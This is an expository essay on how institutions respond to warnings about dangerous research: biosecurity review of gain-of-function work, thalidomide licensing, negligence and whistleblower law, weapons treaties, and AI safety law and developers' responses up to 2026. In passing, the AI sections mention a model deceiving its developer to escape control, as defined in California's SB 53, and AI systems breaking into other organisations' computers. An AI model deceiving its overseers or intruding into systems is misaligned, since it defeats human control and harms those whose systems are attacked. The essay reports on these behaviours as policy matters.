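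The scientists who wrote the *Science* warning believed that nobody was still pursuing mirror bacteria. But according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a July 2026 RAND report says that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. The article does not say whether they still have that goal. RAND's researchers also expected that some scientists might go ahead because they reject the warning or believe they can control the organism.

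### When a norm holds

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Mirror bacteria, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to do the work | Several specialist groups | Many laboratories with access to an IVF clinic | Nobody yet |
| Cost of stopping | A delay to two types of experiment | The chance to be first | A distant goal, but more for work on mirror ribosomes |
| Safer route | Weakened bacteria and better laboratories | Sperm washing | Chemical synthesis |
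| Visibility of a breach | High once published | Known to dozens, public after 17 months | Unclear, with few reliable early signs |
| Those warned helped write the warning | Yes | He Jiankui did not | Some did |

Voluntary moratoria are harder to maintain when more laboratories can do the experiment, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If 200 laboratories can do it and each independently has only a 1% chance of violating the moratorium, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. CRISPR is cheap and easy to use, so scientists who want a norm against editing embryos have to persuade far more people than Paul Berg did for the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments.

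A safer route seems to influence researchers' decisions only if it gives them what they want. The containment levels did so by letting biologists carry on with their experiments. He Jiankui used sperm washing to keep the fathers' HIV from the children, but he also edited the embryos because he wanted to protect the children from infection later in life.

People who help write a warning are probably more likely to follow it, partly because those who sign it already agree with it. Berg's group included the inventors of the technique it warned about, and flu researchers declared their own pause on H5N1 experiments in 2012. Porteus and Pei Duanqing, who both helped write the 2017 report, reportedly criticised He Jiankui's work sharply when they heard of it. He Jiankui had no part in writing the guidance and interpreted it to suit himself.

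His case also suggests that people who see a breach coming need a clear duty to report it and an obvious place to do so. Dozens of people could see his coming, and none of them had either. Biologists have time to arrange both for mirror life. Adamala and colleagues suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks for mirror DNA and RNA, which would show suppliers who was getting close. That will be easier to set up while the buyers are few and none is near success. Early in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a non-mirror synthetic cell, built from non-living chemicals, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations.

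## Review before funding and publication

Dozens of people knew or suspected what He Jiankui was planning, but it was nobody's job to stop him. With review, that job belongs to people who examine a project for possible harm before the scientists receive a grant or publish a paper. If the reviewers are worried, the scientists may have to wait, change the plan or do without the money.

How much review helps depends on when reviewers see the work and whether they can reject it. The United States has tried several forms of review since 2005, mostly because of two bird flu experiments.

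### A board that could only advise

In 2001 Australian researchers reported creating a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Some readers feared that papers like this would help terrorists, and the anthrax letters that autumn made that seem more likely. A National Research Council committee chaired by Gerald Fink later recommended that review begin early in a project. The committee pointed out that colleagues have often heard the results at meetings by the time a scientist submits a manuscript.

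In response, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the board reviewed six manuscripts between then and 2012. Some people took the low number as a sign that dangerous papers were rare, and others as a sign that nobody was finding them.

One of the six described the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, which had killed at least 40 million people. The board approved the paper but suggested changes to the text, and *Science* published it without them. Another paper that year modelled an attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. A senior health official asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to hold it back. The journal delayed it, met with officials and then published it as originally accepted.

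### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread from one person to another. That year two groups funded by the US government reported making versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

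In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. It feared that a person or government might use them to make a similar virus as a weapon. Many critics were more worried about a laboratory accident. Withholding the methods could not prevent an accident, because both groups already had the viruses.

The advice also proved hard to carry out. Health officials and other flu researchers had a legitimate use for the withheld details, so somebody would have had to decide who could see them and keep them confidential. Philip Campbell of *Nature* later told the National Academies that this was not feasible in practice, and that cutting key methods stops other scientists from checking a result. In 2012 his journal adopted a general policy against doing so.

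In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and supported Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. By then the members had heard that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and that the results might help people who monitor flu in poultry to recognise a dangerous strain. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his final version to *Science*, and unlike the board it had the power to refuse. Both papers had been published by the end of June.

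The board's warning came too late to affect the experiments. It delayed publication by about half a year and made the authors revise their papers, but it did not keep the methods secret.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on further work of this kind to give governments time to discuss the risks, and they kept it up for about a year. Stopping was easier for Fouchier and Kawaoka than it would have been a year earlier, because they already had their main results.

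### The case for making the virus

Before 2011, some virologists doubted that H5N1 could ever spread easily among mammals. The experiments showed that it could, which gave governments a reason to take poultry outbreaks more seriously and to prepare vaccines. Researchers who know which changes make the virus spread can also look for them in samples from birds. Flu viruses change constantly in millions of animals without any containment, so a laboratory might find a threat before it appears in the wild.

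Critics answer that many countries test too few birds to use this knowledge, and that a wild virus might become contagious through different changes. Scientists can also learn a good deal from weakened viruses or separate parts of a virus, so the benefit of the dangerous experiment is only what it adds to these safer studies.

Suppose a laboratory working on such a virus has a one in 100,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, so to justify the risk, the research would have to save more than 100 lives a year beyond what safer research would save. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the 2011 experiments were probably easier to justify than repeating them with other strains, because showing for the first time that H5N1 could spread between mammals was worth more than showing it again.

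### When the government stopped paying

In early 2013 the US health department began requiring its own officials to review projects expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals before it funded them. The department could then refuse a project before anyone had made the virus, but the rule covered very few experiments.

In 2014, several safety lapses at government laboratories made accidents as much of a concern as terrorism. That October, the White House paused funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten of them. Either the pause had covered a good deal of work that was not especially dangerous, or officials thought some of the work was too useful to stop.

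NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years, and the health department introduced a new framework. It required funding agencies to refer a proposal to a panel from across the department if the work was likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that might cause a pandemic. The panel advised the agency, which made the final decision.

The panel examined only a handful of projects in its first five years, including flu work by Kawaoka and Fouchier. It approved their work in 2018 without a public announcement, and Kawaoka's group was able to resume. *Science* reported the approvals in February 2019.

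The small number of reviews, like the board's six manuscripts, has two possible explanations. Scientists may have stopped proposing such experiments because they expected trouble, in which case the framework had more effect than the number of reviews shows. But the panel saw only what funding agencies referred to it, so the number would also have been low if the agencies read the definition narrowly.

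### The rules since 2024

In May 2024 the U.S. government combined its rules on dual-use research and on potential pandemic pathogens into one policy. Its *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) gave institutions until 6 May 2025 to prepare. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and required officials to replace the new policy within 120 days.

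NIH responded by ending support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in foreign countries without adequate oversight, and by suspending the rest, according to the University of Maine's summary of its notice. It also required all grant holders to review their own work. The suspensions affected dozens of projects.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's policy of 20 July 2026, took 441 days instead of 120. It covers any research that could cause serious harm to society by producing one of seven outcomes in a biological agent, such as making it more transmissible, letting it infect new hosts or helping it resist treatment. Federal agencies may not fund a project that seeks such an outcome or has a "substantial risk" of producing it. If a project could produce one but the risk is not substantial, an agency may fund it after a review.

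The review works as follows:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research or might be.
2. If it might be, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits before applying. The committee must have at least five members, none with a conflict of interest.
3. If the agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for avoiding the prohibited outcomes.
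4. A single national body examines the assessment and the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency.

Scientists also have to keep checking their work after it is funded. If a result suggests that the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must halt it immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. At Thiokol, by contrast, managers responded to the O-ring warnings by setting up a task force while the shuttle kept flying.

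In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes what he thinks is a prohibition on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He is probably right that the policy prohibits them, since both groups set out to make a virus more transmissible, which is the fourth outcome on the list.

Less obvious cases will be harder to judge. The policy defines a project's "potential" to produce an outcome as a likelihood that experts would consider non-trivial, but gives no figure for that or for a "substantial" risk. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the distinction critical and says institutions will need a defensible procedure for making it. A cautious university may well treat any doubtful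 project as prohibited.

On 28 July NIH confirmed that the projects it had flagged in 2025 would stay paused. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says NIH will lift the pause once agencies have issued their guidance and the national review body exists. The policy gives agencies 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance to institutions, but elsewhere it gives them 180 days, until January 2027, to issue guidance of their own. Universities also have 180 days to set up their committees. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the projects as paused in early September, 16 months after the order.

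### Stanford's review

Stanford University has a milder form of review for AI research. American ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-term effects of applying its results. An AI project may have no human participants, so nobody would normally ask how others might misuse it.

Under the university's Ethics and Society Review, everyone who applies to a large AI grant programme writes a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. A panel of academics from different fields reads the statement and can ask for changes or a discussion. The programme releases the money only after the applicants have completed the process.

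In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, described its first year, when it covered 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

The 58% is a share of the researchers who answered the survey, so it can't be converted into a number of changed proposals. It is also self-reported, and respondents may have answered favorably out of politeness, since they had recently needed the panel's approval to get funding and the people who created the review process ran the survey. "Influenced" could mean a new method or an extra paragraph. Still, the share is much higher than the 15% of life scientists who reported changing their work in the AAAS survey, perhaps because every researcher in the Stanford process had to think about risks before starting.

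### Who notices the danger

| | Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | US framework of 2017 | US policy of 2026 | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When review happens | Before publication | Before funding | Before funding and during the work | Before the grant is paid out |
| Who triggers it | A federal agency | The funding agency | The scientist, the institution or the agency | Nobody needs to, since every applicant takes part |
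| Can reviewers refuse? | No | No, but the agency can | No, but the agency can, and some work is banned outright | They can hold up the money |
| Privately funded work | Covered if the journal cooperates | Escapes | Escapes the ban, but institutions with federal money must report it | Escapes |

Stanford's panel sees projects without anyone first having to recognise them as dangerous. The federal systems depend on someone noticing the danger, and the 2026 policy relies mainly on the lead scientist to do so. Scientists know their experiments best, but they have the most to lose by declaring them dangerous.

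Under the policy, agencies must review the declarations of any proposal they consider funding, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A scientist who wrongly answered "no" would therefore have at most a 25% chance of being audited, and a laboratory that did so on four proposals would have at most a 68% chance of at least one audit. The government may also hold institutions responsible for their scientists' violations, so universities have a reason to check too.

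Honest scientists may miss a danger because they know little about weapons or the people who might want them. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told the National Academies that neither journal editors nor their reviewers had the training to identify research that poses such dangers. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, said that few of his colleagues had heard of the biosecurity board. Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter of Sandia National Laboratories observed that researchers naturally exaggerate the benefits of their work and play down risks they have no specific information about. They thought the problem was less severe at Sandia, where most researchers can see more detailed information about threats.

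Specialists can also be too cautious. In 2013 California researchers found a new strain of the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin, and chose not to publish its genetic sequence because they believed no known antidote worked against it. Scientists later determined that existing antitoxins were effective. The researchers had acted sensibly on what they knew, and a biosecurity expert with the same information would probably have advised the same.

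The obvious solution is for biologists and security specialists to review projects together. The national body will include both, along with experts in medicine, law enforcement and ethics. Intelligence agencies will be able to give it information. This arrangement should help with deliberate misuse, but it will help less with projects that never reach the body because nobody thought to declare them.

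A list of dangerous organisms makes it easier to know what to declare. The 2012 and 2014 rules applied only to 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment. But the list did not include any coronavirus or mousepox, the subject of a 2001 experiment that had helped start the debate. It also covered harmless work on listed organisms. The 2026 policy replaces the list with a judgement about outcomes, which can cover an organism nobody has worried about before but requires much more of the person making it.

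### Delay, and work that moves elsewhere

Scientists object that review holds up useful research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the 2026 policy would damage the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training than prohibit research. Biologists took roughly that approach after Asilomar, when they matched containment to risk instead of banning whole subjects. Under the new policy, moving a prohibited dangerous gain-of-function experiment to a better laboratory does not make it acceptable, though scientists can change the experiment so that it no longer risks a prohibited outcome.

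That is hard to defend for a moderate hazard that good containment could handle. It makes more sense for a virus that could cause a pandemic, because even the best laboratories have accidents.

Past delays support the critics. The researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, the 2014 pause lasted more than three years, and the policy due in 120 days took 441. During a pause there is no decision to appeal, and the officials who let it continue are not the ones harmed by the delay. A deadline for each review, such as the national body's 90 days, helps only if missing it has consequences, and under the policy reviewers are to meet it only "to the extent practicable".

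Reviewing too many projects can also waste time without making anyone safer. In the worked example, a single warning left the probability of danger below the director's 5% threshold, so with only one reviewer, she would continue the project whatever the reviewer said.

Now suppose she sends the reviewer only a riskier type of project, of which one in 20 is dangerous instead of one in 100. She stops if the reviewer warns her, because the probability of danger rises to 17%, and continues otherwise, because it falls to 1.3%. The benefit, the possible loss and the reviewer's accuracy are the same as before, but the review is now worth up to $5.7 million to her because its result affects her decision.

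NIH is trying to make this kind of distinction in its more general safety rules. In August, NIH (2026) proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines, which date from 1976, with a policy that would cover all biological hazards but require less paperwork for low-risk research. It asked for comments by 19 October.

The other objection is that review drives work elsewhere. Funding rules have some reach abroad, and the 2014 pause could affect Fouchier in Rotterdam because NIH funded some of his research. But he could have continued with Dutch or private money. A scientist can also avoid review by publishing early. Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, two lawyers who advised the National Academies' committee, warned that stricter export controls on research results might encourage this, because information that is already public is often exempt.

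It is hard to know how much research has moved abroad, because a scientist who never applies for a grant leaves no application to count. Some of it would probably be less safe there. But a rule that makes dangerous experiments harder to fund can still reduce the total number of them if some of the scientists who lose their grants change subjects rather than move.

The largest gap in U.S. oversight is privately funded research. An institution that receives federal life-science funding must report dangerous gain-of-function research even when others fund it, but a company with no federal funding can run the same experiment without telling anyone. The policy only encourages such companies to adopt similar reviews. Under the policy, those that don't may find it harder to get federal funding later. The U.S. Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require new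 legislation.

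## Legal duties, liability and protection for people who warn

Funding rules bind only people who want public money, but laws can also bind companies that fund their own research. A law can require a company to get a licence before selling a product, make it pay for damage the product causes, require it to report what it knows about risks and protect employees who warn about them, or ban the work altogether. Each of these mechanisms affects a warned developer differently and can fail in its own way.

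### Kelsey and thalidomide

In 1938, after a liquid drug made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, the United States began requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine.

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. A few weeks later she received an application from the William S. Merrell Company to sell thalidomide, a sedative. According to the FDA, the drug was already available in dozens of countries. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* recounts that West Germans were taking a million doses a day and that Merrell regarded American approval as a formality.

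Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide harmed unborn children. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) notes that at first she did not necessarily think the drug was unsafe. She objected that Merrell had not shown it was safe. The company had sent too few reports from doctors, and most were testimonials. She asked for better evidence and rejected the second set of studies too.

In early 1961 Kelsey read a report in the *British Medical Journal* that long-term users of thalidomide had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful form of nerve damage. Merrell had never mentioned it and later claimed not to have known, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. On 25 May she wrote to Joseph Murray, Merrell's representative, that the company apparently did know and had not been open about it. Murray thought the letter "slightly libelous", Kelsey recalled in a memoir quoted in WTOP's *She stood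 between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). He telephoned, wrote to and visited her, and Merrell complained to her superiors. Kelsey also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which Merrell could not supply.

In November 1961, doctors in West Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Worldwide, about 10,000 children were born with damage from the drug. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States. Some of these resulted from tablets that Merrell had given to more than 1,000 doctors as a "trial", which the law then allowed.

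The warning Kelsey had about thalidomide was weak, and it concerned nerve damage rather than the birth defects the drug caused. It was enough for her to withhold approval because she did not need to prove anything. Robert Lund of Thiokol, who was expected to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe, gave way despite having much stronger evidence.

But the 1938 law had a serious weakness. A drug went on sale automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that this happened at least once. Merrell had to supply the evidence, but Kelsey had to keep finding fault with it before each deadline, in an office with seven full-time reviewers. John Swann, an FDA historian, told The World (2013) that the law worked in this case. It did, but Canada also required companies to submit evidence of safety, and Canadians could still buy thalidomide from April 1961,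 so the protection these rules gave depended on how officials applied them.

Congress changed the rule in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which kept a drug off the market until the FDA approved it, even if the decision was late. Companies also had to prove that their drugs worked and get consent from the patients they tested them on. The bill had begun as an attempt to lower drug prices and had nearly failed before newspapers reported how close the country had come to approving thalidomide.

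Licensing can also delay useful drugs or keep them off the market, and that harm is harder to see than an injured child. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. The decline had begun earlier, so the law was probably not the only cause. But licensing officials have reason to be too slow, because they will hear about it if they approve a dangerous drug, while patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know whom to blame.

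### The negligence formula

Most products need no licence. Their makers can sell what they like, but may have to pay if it injures someone.

In January 1944 a tug's crew shifted some mooring lines in New York harbour. A barge loaded with flour broke loose, drifted into a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and could have called for help if he had been on board. Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, made the owner's duty depend on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

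B < P × L

This is the same comparison that set the laboratory director's stopping threshold, except that L now includes everybody's losses. If the director expects to pay for all the damage in court, rather than a tenth of it, she should stop after two warnings instead of four. In practice, judges and juries rarely have figures and mostly ask what a reasonable person would have done.

A warning increases the probability of harm that a court will use to judge negligence. Before anyone warned the director, the expected loss was 1% of $200 million, or $2 million. Giving up the project would have cost $10 million, so continuing was not negligent. After two independent warnings, the expected loss rose to $27.8 million, so continuing became negligent. If the warnings were in writing, the victims' lawyers can also prove that she knew of the risk, and a jury may add punitive damages.

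In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at its competitor Johns-Manville that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". His letters came to light in the 1970s, and workers' lawyers used them to show that the companies had known about the danger for four decades.

A company that can be held liable for risks it knew about might stop selling asbestos, or it might stop mentioning the dangers in letters. Suppose a director cares only about her company's money. If she asks nobody about a project's risks, she can continue without being negligent. If she asks two reviewers, there is a 4.6% chance that both will warn her, and then she must either give up the project or face a lawsuit she would probably lose. Asking therefore costs her company an expected $460,000 plus the reviewers' fees and gains it nothing. The two reviews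 would be worth $820,000 to society as a whole before fees, because they would prevent some of the damage the project might cause.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case brought by an insulation worker with asbestosis, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. They had to keep up with the science and test their products, so ignorance was no defence if a competent manufacturer would have known. Hand's formula supports the same conclusion, because asking two reviewers is itself a precaution, and skipping it is negligent if their fees come to less than $820,000. But if nobody ran a test, a court can only guess what it would have shown. Strict liability avoids this problem by making the company pay whether or not it was careless, so it no longer saves money by remaining ignorant.

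Neither rule works if the company cannot pay for the damage. Suppose the director's company has assets of $50 million. It cannot lose more than that, so her threshold is 10/50, or 20%, and she continues after the second warning. If the possible damage were $2 billion, the right threshold would be 0.5%, but hers would still be 20%. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with thousands of asbestos claims against it. Compulsory insurance helps, because the insurer has money to lose and a reason to inspect, but insurers also go bankrupt, and few would cover a pandemic.

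### Whether protection makes people speak

Licensing and liability both depend on someone passing on what a company's staff have noticed. A law can require people to report dangers and forbid employers from punishing them for it.

The best evidence that legal rules affect how much people report comes from Danish air traffic control. Until 2001, controllers who reported a near miss risked punishment, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Denmark then made reporting compulsory and confidential, and promised not to punish those who reported. In the first year, controllers filed more than 900 reports. Near misses had presumably not become 60 times as common, so most must previously have gone unreported. However, the law changed several things at once, and reporting a near miss usually doesn't threaten the employer's main product.

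Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government often pays whoever reported a fraud a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards therefore seem to matter a good deal to whether employees report fraud. But these were financial frauds, which leave documents and money to recover, and an engineer who prevents an accident doesn't recover any money that could fund a reward.

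Legal protection can also be weaker than it looks. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned listed companies from retaliating against employees who reported fraud. Richard Moberly, a law professor, found that in the act's first three years employees won only 3.6% of the cases that the federal workplace-safety agency decided. Many lost on technical questions, such as whether the act covered them. Some complaints must have been weak, but a lawyer who knew these results could hardly have told an employee that reporting fraud was safe.

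It is harder to tell whether reports improve what companies do. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined nearly two million reports to the internal hotlines of American companies, and found that companies with more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Managers may have fixed the problems they heard about, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and face fewer lawsuits. A complaint also helps only if someone acts on it. After OceanGate dismissed David Lochridge, he complained to the same federal agency, and Coast Guard investigators later called the agency's slow response a missed opportunity to intervene.

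### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the first countries to sign, and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1973 it built Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

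The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. American officials suspected a leak from the plant but could not prove it. Outsiders learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

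Soviet officials apparently also believed that the Americans were cheating. President Nixon had in fact ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but without inspections neither government could reassure the other, so the ban changed little between them.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, have confirmed the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons. They have been less successful with hidden ones. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a large stockpile, but investigators found that its air force used sarin again in 2017. Inspecting for biological weapons would be harder, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines has much the same equipment as one that grows them for weapons. The United States gave a similar reason when it rejected an inspection scheme for biological weapons in 2001, and it also worried about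 drug companies' secrets. Inspectors would not have found everything in the Soviet Union, but in 15 years of visits they would very likely have learned more than Western governments did.

### What AI law requires

As of December 2026, none of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to stop just because it knows a model is dangerous. They mostly require the developer to write down how it handles danger and to report certain events. The European Union comes closest to a duty to stop, because its officials can order a model off the market.

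| Law or agreement | In force in December 2026? | What a developer must do about a known danger | Can officials order a stop under it? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Assess, reduce and report it | Yes, for models on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Follow its own safety framework, publish summaries and report incidents | No | $1 million per violation |
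| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Mostly not yet | Nothing new | No | No new fine for ignoring a danger |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same as in SB 53 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, main duties from 2028 | The same, plus a yearly outside audit | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Whatever it has volunteered to do | No | None |

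The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of them. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, demand that the developer reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission does not have to use these powers, and removing a model from the European market would not stop a company from using it in its own laboratory in California.

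A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act goes further. Companies that sign it undertake to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The duty to follow the framework gives some legal force to the promises in it. For example, a company that has said it will halt at a certain threshold violates the law if it carries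 on. But the company can change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

A dangerous ability that shows up in testing usually does not count as an incident under SB 53. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve actual harm, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials should learn about other dangers from the summaries that developers must submit, normally every three months, on the risks of models they use internally. The law does not specify what officials should do if a summary alarms them.

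Legislators had tried to go further. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, according to LegiPlex's copy of the bill, and would have forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it and brought the law close to the one California had enacted. Opponents argued that nobody could tell in advance which risks were unreasonable. That judgement is difficult, but negligence law required companies to make it long before AI.

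SB 53 gives more help to employees who warn. It protects people whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents if they tell a superior, the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no law. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. Employees rarely won under Sarbanes-Oxley, which used the same test. However, California's employees can go directly to court, while Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws bar private lawsuits.

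Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel for these warnings, give the person who used it monthly updates, and show the reports to directors and officers every quarter. A similar rule at NASA might have carried the engineers' doubts past the managers who did not pass them on, though not overnight. Engineers outside the safety team have less protection, because older California law covers employees who report illegal conduct, and releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal.

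California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state approve bodies to assess AI models, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register with the state. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, but an audit can help reduce liability if the AI later does harm. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up their implementation and to consider placing assessors inside AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch", which someone would still need the authority to use.

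The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. DLA Piper (2026) described this in July as the only such requirement for AI in the United States. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. Illinois also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, as New York does. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in Illinois. This resembles a licence, but the statement lists owners and contact details, not evidence of safety, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day.

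Federal law could still override state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on AI that threatened to displace them, according to the Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). An order cannot do that by itself, but Congress can, and SB 53 expressly yields where federal law takes precedence. Instead of legislation, the federal government has so far offered the White House accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* quotes a description of it as an agreement to "self-police". Because the accord is voluntary, a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

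The duty to document risks may matter more in lawsuits than in regulatory enforcement. The California and Illinois laws leave ordinary liability in place, and a developer's own risk assessment is a recorded warning. If the developer releases the model anyway and someone is hurt, the victims' lawyers will ask for the assessment, as asbestos workers' lawyers asked for Simpson's letters. This gives developers a reason to act on what they find, but also to word their findings carefully. The threat of liability works best for accidents that a developer could afford to pay for. The largest developers could probably survive a $1 billion judgment, but none could compensate the victims of a pandemic that its model had helped someone start.

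## Which warnings AI developers acted on, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, no law required AI developers to stop, so they mostly decided for themselves how to respond to warnings. These warnings came as arguments in letters and essays, as test results, and as incidents in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. Companies changed little in response to arguments alone. They did more after tests and incidents, but usually made a repair and resumed work within weeks.

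### Letters and essays

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Elon Musk. They wanted a pause that covered all the main developers and that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly.

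No major developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In May Google said it was training Gemini, which it later claimed beat GPT-4 on most tests. Anthropic's release of Claude 2 in July was probably compatible with the letter, because the model was not clearly stronger than GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But the letter probably did not change OpenAI's decision. Altman criticised it, and a company that has just released a large model has ordinary reasons to wait before starting the next one.

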